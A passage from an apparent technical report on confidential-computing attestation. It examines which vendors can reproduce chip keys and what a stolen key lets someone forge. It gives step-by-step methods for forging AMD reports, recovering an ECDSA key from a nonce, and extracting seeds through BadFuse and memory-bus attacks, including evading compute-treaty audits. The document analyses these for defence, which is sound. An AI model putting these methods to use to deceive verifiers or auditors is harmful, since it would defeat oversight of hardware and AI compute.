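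The vendor now releases version 2, which fixes the bug. The boot ROM stops one step earlier and gives the new firmware the secret 779, which the attacker does not have. Once verifiers require version 2, the attacker can't deceive them with the stolen secret. If someone later breaks version 2, they get 779 and can calculate the secrets for versions 1 and 0. Anyone who has the seed can calculate all four secrets, including the one for version 3, even if nobody has written that version yet.

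Designers could have made every version's key independent, but it is useful for a newer version to be able to derive older versions' keys. Shen and Qin (2026) note in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that AMD deliberately uses this property to support attestation after a rollback to an earlier version. According to Anati, Intel's sealing keys have it so that updated software can read data that an older version encrypted.

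Shen and Qin reverse-engineered the actual calculation on Milan. Each component has a version from 0 to 255, and the fuses hold a 32-byte seed that corresponds to version 255. If the bootloader is at version 4, the boot ROM hashes the seed 251 times. It then puts zeros in front of the result and hashes once more to get the starting secret for the next layer. The zeros keep this secret separate from the chain of version secrets.

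The same calculation continues for the main security firmware and then for the processor's microcode, the low-level code that controls how it executes instructions. The final secret, and with it the VCEK, therefore depends on three version numbers. Before handing over control, the boot ROM locks the seed's fuses so later firmware cannot read them until the next power cycle. Shen and Qin found a way to recover the seed despite the lock and disclosed it to AMD in April 2026.

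Caliptra's derivation uses a hash of the firmware, whereas Milan's uses only the version number. Any two pieces of firmware that AMD has signed with the same version number get the same key, even if one of them is malicious. AMD's firmware-signing key is therefore as sensitive as its certificate keys. Shen and Qin discuss adding firmware hashes to the derivation, but this would remove the rollback feature and stop AMD from issuing several releases under one version number.

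### Whether AMD keeps the seed

AMD's specification does not cover who generates the seed or whether anyone keeps a copy. Shen and Qin found no public documentation of how AMD protects the seed. The best evidence is therefore how the certificate service behaves.

AMD says it generates each VCEK certificate on request and does not store it. In a worked example on the IETF's wiki, someone requested a certificate for a Milan chip at 10:27:23 on 16 April 2025, and its validity began at 10:27:23 on 15 April. AMD backdates certificates by one day to allow for inaccurate clocks, so the service must have created this one within a second of the request, which fits AMD's account.

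The certificate contained a public key that was not in the request, so AMD's service must have found or calculated that key from something it already had. The key cannot have come from the hardware identifier. On Turin, the identifier is a random eight-byte number, much too short to contain the key. On Milan, it is 64 bytes long, but according to Shen and Qin it comes from an older key that never changes and has its own seed in a different set of fuses.

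The simplest explanation is that AMD has each chip's seed, or can regenerate it from a master secret, and repeats the chip's calculation for whatever versions a customer requests. This would also explain how AMD can certify keys for unreleased firmware, when no chip could yet be running it and reporting its public key. Under the specification, customers may fetch these certificates in advance so that they can install an update without waiting.

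AMD could have avoided keeping the seeds by calculating a table of public keys in advance and then destroying the secrets. The table for each Milan chip would need about 537 million public keys, or 26 gigabytes in compact form, to cover every permitted combination of versions. Turin has an extra firmware component, which raises the total to about 69 billion keys and more than three terabytes per chip.

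A smaller table would be feasible. Twenty planned versions of each of Milan's four version fields would give 160,000 combinations, taking up about eight megabytes. The specification is also inconsistent about how far ahead customers can request versions. According to a list of errors elsewhere in it, the service rejects any version above the latest one. A table of planned versions would fit that restriction, but AMD would have had to decide on the version numbers before destroying the seed, and a mistake would leave it unable to certify a later update.

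AMD might instead keep the secret for the highest version it expects to use and destroy the original seed. This would make little practical difference, because AMD could still derive the keys for all lower versions from that secret.

**AMD can probably reproduce every chip's attestation key, but this is an inference from how the service works, and AMD has not confirmed it.** The HSMs may prevent any individual employee from seeing a seed, but whoever controlled the HSMs could still use them to derive the keys.

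### One key for a whole cloud company

AMD also offers cloud companies the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key, or VLEK, which their machines can use to sign reports instead of the chip-specific VCEK. Each VLEK belongs to one cloud company and one combination of firmware versions, and the company loads it into its machines.

AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) describes a 256-bit seed for each combination of cloud company and processor product. Each seed produces a hash stick, AMD's term for a chain of hashes like the one above. A cloud company requests hash sticks from the Key Distribution System, which identifies the company by the certificate it presents when it connects. Shen and Qin say the VCEK provides the secure channel for loading the key into the chip.

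A VLEK certificate chains to the same AMD root as a VCEK certificate, through a different intermediate key. It contains the cloud company's name where a VCEK certificate contains the chip's hardware identifier. This lets the company avoid revealing which chip served which customer. The verifier learns less, because thousands of machines may hold the same key and the certificate does not show which one signed.

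AMD does not state outright that it keeps the VLEK seed, but the document strongly implies it. The seed is fixed, and AMD's system has to derive new hash sticks from it whenever the cloud company asks, so AMD must either store the seed or be able to regenerate it. A table of public keys would not be enough, because a hash stick is secret and nobody could produce one from public keys.

### Nvidia's GPUs

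Nvidia introduced confidential computing on its H100 GPU. According to the company's public description, each H100 receives a unique elliptic-curve key pair during manufacturing. The private key goes into the GPU's fuses, and Nvidia uses the public key to issue the device's certificate. The certificate chain runs from an Nvidia root through intermediate authorities to the individual GPU, which certifies the key that signs its attestation reports.

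That description fits both injection and on-chip generation, so it does not show who else could have the private key. Nvidia could run its certificate authority without keeping any GPU's private key if each GPU certifies its own later keys, as a Caliptra chip does. The argument about AMD's service therefore does not apply to Nvidia, and whether Nvidia can reproduce a GPU's key is still an open question.

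Nvidia also runs a verification service, the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service, which checks a GPU's report and returns a signed result. Customers can instead check the report with software on their own machine, using certificates, revocation information and reference measurements from Nvidia. Using the service saves work but adds another key to trust. Anyone with the key that signs these results could falsely declare a GPU genuine without having any GPU's private key, and a customer who looked only at the result would not notice.

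### Cloud companies with their own roots

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers attestation that involves no signature from Intel, AMD or Nvidia. Its Nitro system combines custom hardware with Amazon's own hypervisor, and customers can run isolated virtual machines called Nitro Enclaves on it. The hypervisor measures the enclave and supplies a signed attestation document, whose certificates lead to a root certificate that AWS publishes.

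The customer trusts one company, AWS, to design the isolation, operate the servers and certify the keys. This may be adequate if the main worry is an intruder or a careless administrator elsewhere in the customer's own organisation, but it offers much less protection against AWS itself. The arrangement lacks the separation between chipmaker and operator that the Trusted Computing Group counts in favour of attestation.

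AWS also rents out machines with AMD's SEV-SNP, and these sign their reports with a VLEK. The VLEK's certificate chains to AMD's root but identifies AWS rather than a particular chip.

Microsoft Azure's confidential virtual machines run on AMD and Intel processors that produce reports signed under the chipmakers' roots. Customers can check these reports themselves, but Microsoft also offers a service, Azure Attestation, that checks the evidence and issues a token with Microsoft's signature. Programs that release decryption keys often check only this token, so their root of trust is Microsoft, whichever company made the processor.

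Azure also gives virtual machines a virtual TPM, which imitates a TPM chip in software. On "trusted launch" machines, which do not encrypt memory against the operator, Microsoft certifies the virtual TPM's attestation key. A verifier who receives a valid TPM signature from Azure therefore needs to check whether it is backed by a hardware report or only by Microsoft's certificate.

### Who can reproduce each secret

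| Secret | Who holds it | Can the vendor reproduce it? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel root and intermediate CA keys | Intel | Yes, Intel holds them | Intel |
| Intel root provisioning key | The processor and Intel | Yes, from Intel's database | Intel; *Supporting Intel(r) SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* |
| Intel PCK, single processor | The processor, which derives it | Yes, from the root provisioning key | *Supporting Intel(r) SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* |
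| Intel root seal key | The processor | No, if Intel erased it as it says | Intel |
| Intel platform keys, several processors | The server's processors, and Intel at least briefly | Yes if CachedKeys is "true"; otherwise no, if Intel discarded them | Intel |
| AMD root and intermediate CA keys | AMD | Yes, AMD holds them | AMD |
| AMD VCEK seed | The chip, and probably AMD | Probably, by inference | AMD; Shen and Qin |
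| AMD VLEK seed | AMD | Yes, by strong implication | AMD |
| Nvidia GPU device key | The GPU; other copies unknown | Not established | Nvidia's public description |
| AWS Nitro root key | AWS | Yes, AWS holds it | AWS's public description |
| Azure Attestation token key | Microsoft | Yes, Microsoft controls it | Microsoft's public description |

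## What each key lets its holder forge

A forged report depends on four premises:

1. A distant verifier receives only data: a report, its signature and some certificates.
2. Whether the signature passes depends only on the report, the signature and the public key in the chip's certificate.
3. Anyone with the matching private key can compute a passing signature for any report, on any computer.
4. Someone other than the chip has, or can get, a private key that the vendor has certified.

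If all four are true, that person can write a report describing any software, and the verifier will accept it. The verifier could not detect the forgery by examining the signature more closely, because AMD's chips sign with ECDSA, an elliptic-curve method that mixes a fresh random number into every signature. A laptop and a processor with the same key therefore produce signatures that look equally random.

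Premises 2 and 3 describe how digital signatures work, so engineers have to attack the other premises. They can attack premise 4 by ensuring that nobody ever has a copy of the chip's key, although the vendor could still certify other keys. They can attack premise 1 by giving the verifier evidence besides the machine's own data, such as an inspector's findings or a public log. Requiring signatures from several companies leaves every premise true of each key, but a forger then needs several keys.

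### Copying one chip's key

Someone who has copied one AMD chip's attestation key, either from AMD's records or by attacking the chip in a laboratory, can forge reports from that chip. A forged report must show the identifier and firmware versions in the chip's certificate, but the forger can choose everything else, including the measurement.

A forger who steals one chip's key can deceive far more people than the users of that machine. A verifier normally accepts any genuine chip from the vendor, so every such verifier will accept the stolen key, and a thousand ordinary servers could use it at the same time. A verifier with a list of expected chips is safer, because it accepts the stolen key only if that key's chip is on the list.

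On an Intel machine, a thief with the PCK can forge quotes indirectly. The thief generates an attestation key on a laptop, uses the PCK to sign the statement that this key originated on genuine hardware, and then signs quotes with the attestation key.

Intel can add the stolen PCK's certificate to the revocation list for whichever of its two intermediate authorities issued it, and verifiers will refuse the key once they have the new list. If the thief has only the PCK for one firmware version, the owner can update the processor's firmware and get a certificate for its next PCK. A thief with the root provisioning key could calculate that PCK too, so the processor could never attest securely again. Someone who copied Intel's whole database could calculate the PCKs of every processor in it, and the only complete remedy would be to replace those processors.

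A standard revocation list can't revoke just one AMD chip, so each verifier would have to block the chip's identifier or require newer firmware on every machine. Requiring newer firmware also shuts out uncompromised machines until they update, and it fails if the thief has the seed.

It is unclear how long recovery takes. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, a question on Intel's forum, Elod asked which recovery procedures Intel supports, how long they take and when verifiers would start rejecting the stolen key. The thread had no replies. Recovery can't start until somebody notices the theft, and Elod pointed out that a thief could extract the key months or years before a buyer installs the processor, for instance if the processor is second-hand.

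### Certifying a chip that does not exist

A forger who can use the AMD SEV Key, which signs chip certificates, doesn't need a secret from any chip. The forgery would go like this:

1. The forger generates an elliptic-curve key pair on a laptop, of the same type that AMD's chips use.
2. They invent a hardware identifier, which for a Turin chip is eight random bytes. They write a certificate containing this identifier, the laptop's public key and the latest firmware versions.
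3. They sign the certificate with the AMD SEV Key.
4. A verifier connects and sends a nonce. The forger's program generates a session key and fills in a report with the nonce, a hash of the session key, the invented identifier and the measurement of the software that the verifier expects. It marks debugging as off.
5. The program signs the report with the laptop's private key. It sends the report with the invented chip's certificate and AMD's genuine intermediate certificate.
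6. The verifier follows the signatures up to its own copy of AMD's root key, and they are all correct. Neither certificate is on a revocation list, and the nonce, firmware versions and measurement are as expected.
7. The verifier accepts the machine. The user's app encrypts a message for the session key, and the forger reads it.

Someone who stole the signing key could forge a certificate. Someone who controls the hardware security module (HSM) that holds the key could get the same certificate without stealing the key, and so could a government that ordered the vendor to sign.

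A verifier could ignore the certificate in step 5 and request one from AMD's certificate service instead. The service derives public keys from its own records, so it should either reject the request or return a certificate whose key doesn't match the signature. This check would catch a thief who had only the signing key, but not someone who controlled the service. The check also wouldn't work if the verifier relied on the operator's cached copies of certificates.

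The forger can invent as many chips as they like, so blocking them one at a time won't stop the forgeries. Refusing certificates issued after the theft won't work either, because the forger can backdate them. AMD would have to revoke the intermediate certificate, and every genuine chip under it would need a new certificate.

AMD could probably issue replacement certificates without touching the machines, since its service can already produce each chip's public key. Intel could do the same for single-processor servers. The secrets that make these companies attractive to thieves would therefore speed up recovery. A vendor that kept no secrets would have to collect public keys from machines in the field, and would need a reliable factory list to tell real chips from invented ones. Issuing the certificates might take days, but replacing cached copies in data centres and updating verifiers would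 probably take weeks.

Under Intel's certificates, a thief who has an intermediate key can certify machines but not further authorities. The same key also signs the revocation list for those machines. If the thief could get a false list to verifiers, they could leave stolen keys off it or use it to block honest servers.

With a root key, the thief could also create new intermediate authorities, and no higher authority exists to revoke the root. Every program that checks reports would need an update to stop trusting it. For Meta's chat service, that would mean a new version of the app on every user's phone. A verifier that nobody updated could stay vulnerable until the root certificate expired, and Intel's doesn't expire for decades.

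Intel's root also certifies a TCB Signing key, which signs the data that verifiers use to check whether firmware is up to date. (TCB stands for trusted computing base, the hardware and software that security depends on.) A thief couldn't forge a quote with this key alone, but could mark a vulnerable firmware version as up to date, making keys stolen from old firmware useful again.

### Forging for a whole cloud company

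Anyone who holds the seed behind a cloud company's VLEK can sign for the company's entire fleet of one AMD product. AMD routinely certifies these keys, so the forger doesn't need a CA key. Because the company's machines share each key, a verifier can't block the forger without also blocking the honest machines.

If the thief has only the secret for one firmware version, the company can move to a newer version. If the thief has the seed itself, AMD would have to create a new one, and the company would have to load new keys into possibly thousands of machines.

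Each honest machine still has its own VCEK. The company could switch to those keys fairly quickly if its customers' verifiers accepted them, but customers could then see which chip had served them.

### Signing malicious firmware

A real chip can also produce false reports if its firmware is malicious. Someone with AMD's firmware-signing key could write firmware that puts a chosen hash in the report instead of the real measurement, sign that firmware, and install it on a machine they own. A Milan chip would sign the false report with its normal, certified key, which doesn't depend on the firmware's contents.

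A forger would need only one machine, which could sign reports for any number of ordinary servers elsewhere. The firmware could also export the key, and then the forger would no longer need the chip.

This forger can give malicious firmware the newer version number, so demanding a newer version wouldn't stop them. AMD would have to make its chips refuse firmware signed with the old key, but the forger would keep a chip that still accepted it. Since verifiers couldn't distinguish that chip from an uncompromised one, they might have to stop trusting the whole product line.

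Caliptra's design protects better against malicious firmware because its certificates include the firmware's hash. A verifier that accepts only known hashes would reject the malicious firmware even if it had a valid vendor signature. On Intel machines, the closest equivalent to the firmware-signing key is the enclave-signing key, whose holder could use a real machine's PCK to certify an attestation key from a laptop.

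### Keys and consequences

The recovery times here are rough estimates, based on how each key or certificate reaches verifiers.

| Key | Machines the holder can impersonate | What must change | Likely recovery time | Effect on honest machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chip's attestation key, for one firmware version | That chip | Verifiers block the key or demand newer firmware | Days to weeks after discovery | The chip needs an update; on AMD, others may too |
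| One chip's fused secret | That chip, with any firmware | Verifiers block the chip for good | Days to weeks after discovery | The chip can't attest securely again |
| A vendor's database of fused secrets | Every chip in the database | The chips themselves | Years | Verifiers can't rely on any of them |
| Intermediate CA key | Any number of invented chips | The intermediate certificate | Weeks | All chips under it need new certificates |
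| Root CA key | Any number of invented chips, under invented authorities | The root key in every verifier | Months, or longer for neglected verifiers | All chips under it need new certificates |
| Intel TCB Signing key | None without another stolen key | That key's certificate | Days to weeks | Verifiers need newly signed version data |
| VLEK seed | One cloud company's fleet of one product | The seed and all keys derived from it | Weeks | They can use their VCEKs in the meantime |
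| AMD firmware-signing key | Any real chip the holder can install firmware on | Possibly the whole product line | Possibly never for existing chips | Verifiers can't distinguish them from the forger's chip |
| A verification service's signing key | Any machine the service could approve | The service's key | Days | They need new approvals |

### What a forged report cannot do

A forger usually has to wait for people to connect. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the IETF, lists attestation keys, memory-encryption keys and connection keys separately because different parts of the system generate them. A thief with only an attestation key therefore can't read a running virtual machine or decrypt traffic recorded last year. Malicious firmware is more dangerous, because on AMD's chips the processor that runs it also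 manages that machine's memory encryption.

Forgers can still read stored data if its owner releases decryption keys to any machine with a valid report. Gloria Z sensibly recommends that AI companies release the keys to their model weights only after checking attestation, but a forger who passed the check would receive the keys and could decrypt any copy of the weights they had obtained.

Sometimes the forger owns the machines and wants to deceive an auditor, so no customer has to connect. Gloria Z considers a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 operations a second. One per cent of them would take about 100 days to reach 10^24 operations, a threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An owner who held the keys of those 100 GPUs could train a forbidden model on them while an ordinary server reported approved work in their place.

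### Relaying a genuine report

In a relay attack, the client receives a genuine report from a machine other than the one it is talking to. Many services send the report during the TLS handshake, the exchange that sets up an encrypted web connection. Sardar and colleagues used ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol, to model seven ways of tying the report to the connection. These used nonces, the server's public key, a value derived early in the handshake, and combinations of the three. All seven allowed relaying.

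The attacker needs the private key that a genuine virtual machine uses for its connections. When a client connects to the attacker's machine, the attacker passes the client's nonce to the genuine virtual machine and gets back a report containing the nonce and a hash of the public key. The attacker forwards this report to the client and completes the handshake with the stolen key. Every check succeeds, and the client encrypts its data for the attacker. The Secure Processor signs whatever the virtual machine puts in the free field, so the report can't prove that only the virtual machine has the private key.

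Getting that key is hard. Sardar and colleagues' attack affects Cocos, a confidential computing system for AI. An attacker would need physical access or an advanced attack on the processor, according to OffSeq's entry on the flaw, *CVE-2026-33697*. Sardar and colleagues add that a poor random number generator could also expose the key. They point to a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, in which some instructions could return insufficiently random values while signalling success.

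They also consider Meta's AI service vulnerable, because the app's check on the session key doesn't stop an attacker who has extracted the key's private half from the genuine virtual machine.

Sardar and colleagues recommend attesting after the handshake and tying the report to a secret that both ends of the connection derive. This would not prevent forgery, because the forger's machine is the other end of the connection, so it knows the secret and can put the correct value in the report. Conversely, revoking a chip's certificate is the wrong response to relaying, because nobody has stolen the chip's key.

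### Breaking the signature algorithm

Breaking a signature algorithm means calculating the private key from the public key, which vendors publish in certificates. A forger who could do this wouldn't need to steal anything, so the vendor would have no break-in to discover.

AMD's root and intermediate keys are 4,096-bit RSA keys. Intel's root, intermediate authorities and PCKs all use P-256, a standard elliptic curve with 256-bit keys. AMD's chip keys use the larger P-384 curve, as do the root certificates for Nvidia's GPUs and AWS's Nitro Enclaves.

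An RSA public key contains the product of two secret primes. The number 3,233 from the hash example is 53 × 61, so it can serve as a tiny RSA key, with 17 as the public exponent. To check a signature, the verifier raises it to the 17th power, divides by 3,233 and compares the remainder with the hash of the message. Someone who finds the two primes can calculate the private exponent, 2,753, which leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 17 and divided by 52 × 60.

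To sign a message whose hash is 65, the forger raises 65 to the power of 2,753, divides by 3,233 and gets a remainder of 588. The verifier raises 588 to the power of 17, divides by 3,233, gets a remainder of 65 and accepts the signature. Real RSA keys are safe only because nobody can find their primes.

In *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…*, McPherrin (2026) recovered the private key for a real root. In 1999, Netscape's browser trusted this 512-bit root from E-Certify, a Canadian certificate authority (CA) that has long since closed. McPherrin found the public key in an archived installer and factored it with existing software on a desktop computer, gaining the CA's signing power without any access to the CA. The private key is harmless now because Netscape removed the root in 2002.

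Factoring records advanced quickly in September 2026. Eric Lu announced the factors of RSA-260, a challenge number with 862 bits. As Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reported, an Anthropic researcher then broke the record again using Claude, the company's AI model. The researcher, Stephen Weis, published the two primes of this 896-bit number, so anyone can check the result by multiplying them. The work took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*

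These keys are still far smaller than AMD's. *New RSA number factored* (2026) estimates that breaking 862-bit RSA is about as hard as guessing a 74-bit key, and breaking 2,048-bit RSA is about as hard as guessing a 107-bit key. The larger RSA key would take about 2^33, or nearly nine billion, times as much work to break, and AMD's root keys are twice as long, at 4,096 bits. *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* (Ferreira, 2026) describes an attack that needs less computing power, on RSA without padding, a formatting step before signing. AMD's certificates use padding, so the attack doesn't apply directly.

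Public records for breaking elliptic-curve keys are even further from the key sizes in use. ECDLP LIVE's *Hall of Fame*, a table of challenges, still lists a 131-bit curve from 1997 as unsolved. The standard general method would need about 2^65 operations to solve that curve, 2^128 for P-256 and 2^192 for P-384.

Public records may no longer be a good guide. On 2 December 2026, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but said these did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but didn't name the algorithms.

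The National Security Agency (NSA) told operators to look for elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, but still allowed P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA for roots. From this, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda (2026) concludes in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that 256-bit curves such as P-256 are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already specified the same choices. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, who had been briefed, was more pessimistic than either. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes him telling people to assume that the problem affects anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves.

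The public evidence gives Intel's customers more reason to worry than AMD's, though it doesn't show that P-256 is broken. Intel's root key is below the NSA's current minimum for roots, while AMD's is above it. If Valsorda is right, someone with enough computing power could calculate Intel's root key from a certificate that anyone can download, and the same is true of AMD's if Prince is right.

The leading replacement is ML-DSA. Anthropic recently found a new quantum attack on the kind of mathematics behind it. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack needs far more computation than earlier ones, which were already impractical. The group recommends continuing the move, combining schemes based on different mathematics, and making each scheme easy to replace.

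Replacement is difficult on chips already in use. Their firmware, and sometimes their boot ROM, must support the new algorithm. Verifiers must add the new root and stop accepting the old one, which a forger could otherwise still use. The vendor also has to certify each chip's new key. If it has a copy of the chip's secret, it could calculate that key itself. Otherwise, it could ask the chip to sign a request with its old key, but that signature no longer proves the request came from the chip once someone can break the old algorithm.

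## Keys and signatures obtained by attacking chips

Researchers had extracted attestation keys from chips well before 2025. In 2018 Foreshadow, a software attack on the way Intel processors run instructions ahead of time, exposed the attestation keys of SGX machines, and Intel issued new firmware. In 2021 Buhren and colleagues attacked AMD's Secure Processor by briefly disturbing its supply voltage. According to Shen and Qin, this let the team bypass a signature check in the boot ROM, load firmware with the highest possible version number, and extract secret seeds from three generations of chips. In August 2024 a researcher affiliated with the security firm Positive Technologies announced that he had extracted Intel's root provisioning key, the fused secret behind a processor's attestation keys. Intel (2024) replied that he had used old flaws on an old platform without the recommended protections.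 It added that the key was still encrypted and that breaking the encryption would compromise only that machine.

### Recognising secrets on the memory bus

A server's memory modules connect to the processor through a set of wires called the memory bus. A TEE encrypts the data it sends over this bus. An interposer is a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot and can record or interfere with the traffic.

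Recording encrypted traffic is useful to an attacker because server TEEs use deterministic encryption. If the processor writes the same data to the same address twice, the same ciphertext (encrypted data) appears on the wires both times. An eavesdropper can't decrypt it but can recognise when it repeats. SGX on personal computers didn't have this weakness, because its encryption changed with every write (*TEE Anchor*, 2026). *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) says the server version gave up such protections so that it could encrypt up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

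A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published two attacks of this kind in October 2025. The first, WireTap, worked on Intel servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. It required physical access and an interposer made from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. The team recovered the quoting enclave's signing key, within 45 minutes according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

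TEE.fail extended the attack to DDR5, the memory in current servers, and to TDX. An earlier paper had put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues spent under $1,000 and used tweezers, simple soldering irons and outdated test instruments. Their interposer could monitor only one of the server's many memory channels, so they modified the operating system to place the data they wanted on that channel. The extraction took about 15 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum.

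Chuang and colleagues extracted the PCK, the key that Intel certifies for each machine. The Provisioning Certification Enclave uses it to make ECDSA signatures, each with a fresh random number, *k*. The software multiplies a point on an elliptic curve by *k*. To save time, it first fills a table with small multiples of the point, then works through *k* a few bits at a time and fetches the table entry for those bits. The researchers recorded each entry's ciphertext as the enclave filled the table. When the enclave later fetched an entry, they recognised its ciphertext and learned those bits of *k*.

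Anyone who knows *k* for a single signature can calculate the private key. The signature contains two numbers, *r* and *s*, which satisfy

*s* × *k* = hash + *r* × private key

where both sides are remainders after division by a fixed number. Suppose that the fixed number is 101, the hash is 65, *r* is 15 and *s* is 19. Without *k*, the equation has two unknowns. If the attacker learns that *k* is 22, the left side is 418, which leaves a remainder of 14. The private key must then be 37, because 65 + 15 × 37 is 620, which also leaves 14. Real keys have 256 bits, but the calculation is still quick.

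Chuang and colleagues used the PCK to forge a TDX quote with nonsensical measurements. The quote passed verification with the status "UpToDate", Intel's highest trust level.

They also deceived customers who checked the GPU. The team attacked two applications built on Dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running applications inside TDX. It ran both applications, one of them a front end for a language model, without any TEE protection while they passed Nvidia's attestation check. The team didn't need an Nvidia key, because it combined a forged Intel quote with a genuine Nvidia report relayed from a GPU in a different computer. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* explains that Nvidia's reports don't identify the virtual machine that a GPU is serving.

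The result was narrower on AMD's side. In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues describe stealing signing keys from OpenSSL, a common encryption library, inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5. Those keys would not let an attacker forge an AMD report, though a stolen connection key could let them relay one. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk nevertheless credits TEE.fail with extracting attestation keys from both companies' processors.

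Replacing the stolen PCK through a firmware update would do little to help an Intel customer, because an attacker who still has the machine can extract the new key the same way. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption with a microcode update.

### BadFuse and the seed of an AMD chip

TEE.fail gives an attacker the key for a machine's current firmware. BadFuse, which Shen and Qin disclosed in 2026, requires no special equipment and gives an attacker the secret seed from which an AMD Milan processor derives its attestation keys for every firmware version.

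The attacker needs full control of the server's software and must be able to rewrite the flash memory that stores its firmware. A customer who only rents a virtual machine can't rewrite that memory, but an administrator can often do so remotely through the server's management controller. SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand an attacker with this much control.

BadFuse starts from a flaw that AMD disclosed in 2021. AMD had distributed some Milan firmware encrypted, and had signed the encrypted file but not the decrypted code. An attacker who substituted a different decryption key could make the Secure Processor run different instructions while AMD's signature stayed valid. Milan checks the decryption key, but the check relies on a secret shared by every Milan processor, so anyone who extracts that secret from one chip can defeat the check on all of them.

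A wrong decryption key turns nearly the whole file into noise, but the attacker can choose the first instruction by trying about 2^32 keys, which takes a few minutes on average. Controlling a second instruction would take about 2^64 attempts, which is infeasible, but one is enough because it can direct the processor to code the attacker has already placed in its memory. Shen and Qin call this part of the attack MilanLaunchy.

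AMD's hash chain did much to limit the damage from this flaw. In 2021 AMD stopped encrypting the firmware and raised its version number. A server's owner can still reinstall the old firmware, because nobody can change the boot ROM and Milan doesn't refuse old bootloaders. But the old firmware receives only the secret for its own version, and an attacker can't work back from that secret to the seed.

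BadFuse recovers the seed itself. Shen and Qin confirmed that the boot ROM's lock on the secret fuses blocks reads but not writes. AMD's firmware has a function for blowing fuses because some server makers want to tie a processor permanently to their own firmware. Shen and Qin found that the same function works on the secret fuses.

They found two ways to exploit this. One uses an undocumented feature that lets a chip trust a different firmware-signing key if the fuses contain that key's hash. The attacker writes the hash of their own key into the fuses, then signs firmware as version 255, whose secret is the seed itself.

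The other method finds the seed one bit at a time. Blowing a fuse changes a 0 to a 1 and has no effect on a bit that is already 1. The attacker blows one fuse, restarts the server and checks whether the attestation key the chip derives has changed. If it has, the bit was 0; otherwise it was 1. With a four-bit seed of 0110, the key would change only after the first and fourth attempts. A real seed has 256 bits, so at five minutes a restart the process would take about 21 hours.

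The second method ends with every bit of the chip's seed set to 1. The chip can no longer derive the keys that match its AMD certificates, but the attacker, who recorded the original bits, can derive them on a laptop. Both methods permanently change fuses, so someone inspecting the chip might find traces of an attack, but a remote verifier would see only valid signatures.

As with any stolen seed, requiring newer firmware doesn't help. A report also doesn't show whether someone has attacked the chip named in it. A cautious verifier could accept only Milan chips whose whole history it knows, or stop accepting Milan altogether.

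Shen and Qin reported MilanLaunchy to AMD on 6 January 2026 and BadFuse on 8 April. AMD asked them to keep MilanLaunchy secret until 12 May because the flaw also affects some of its workstation processors. AMD's reply to the BadFuse report, dated 29 April and reproduced in an appendix to their paper, said its internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary on this ticket". AMD's reason was that BadFuse depends on MilanLaunchy, which exploits a vulnerability AMD had already disclosed.

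This is a poor reason because the 2021 fix left the old flaw exploitable and relied on the hash chain to make it harmless, and BadFuse defeats the hash chain. AMD says in its security brief *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) that the attack "is not possible on modern firmware". That may reassure a server's owner, but it doesn't help a customer whose adversary owns the server and can install the old firmware.

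AMD is right that an attacker must exploit another flaw before using BadFuse, and Shen and Qin tested it only on Milan. AMD's later Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors check the decrypted firmware against a signed hash, which blocks MilanLaunchy. It is unknown whether their secret fuses have better write protection. Shen and Qin couldn't tell whether Milan lacks such protection or ships with it switched off. AMD designed error-correction and checksum features that would detect tampering with the seed, but left them disabled.

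### Making a real chip sign a false report

An attacker may not need the key. The DDRop and Mior attacks make a genuine processor sign a false measurement. Researchers at KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google disclosed DDRop in September 2026, and Mior comes from a team at ETH Zurich.

DDRop exploits the lack of a freshness guarantee in server TEEs. The processor can't tell whether the encrypted data it reads is the latest version. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built an interposer that makes a memory module silently discard a write, so the old contents stay in place. The parts cost $159. Earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory bus, but this one runs at full speed and takes minutes to install. After that, the attacker does everything in software.

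On Intel TDX, the researchers discarded the writes that prepare a new page table, the structure that maps a virtual machine's addresses to physical memory. The processor then used a table containing old data chosen by the attacker. This let a virtual machine controlled by the attacker access its own protected records and replace its launch measurement with that of a trusted program. When the virtual machine requested an attestation report, Intel's firmware produced a valid one with the false measurement.

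After Battering RAM, an earlier interposer attack, Intel (2025) suggested that customers use TDX's optional cryptographic integrity mode as additional protection. With DDRop, the researchers read another customer's memory only in the default mode (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026), but they could forge measurements in both modes.

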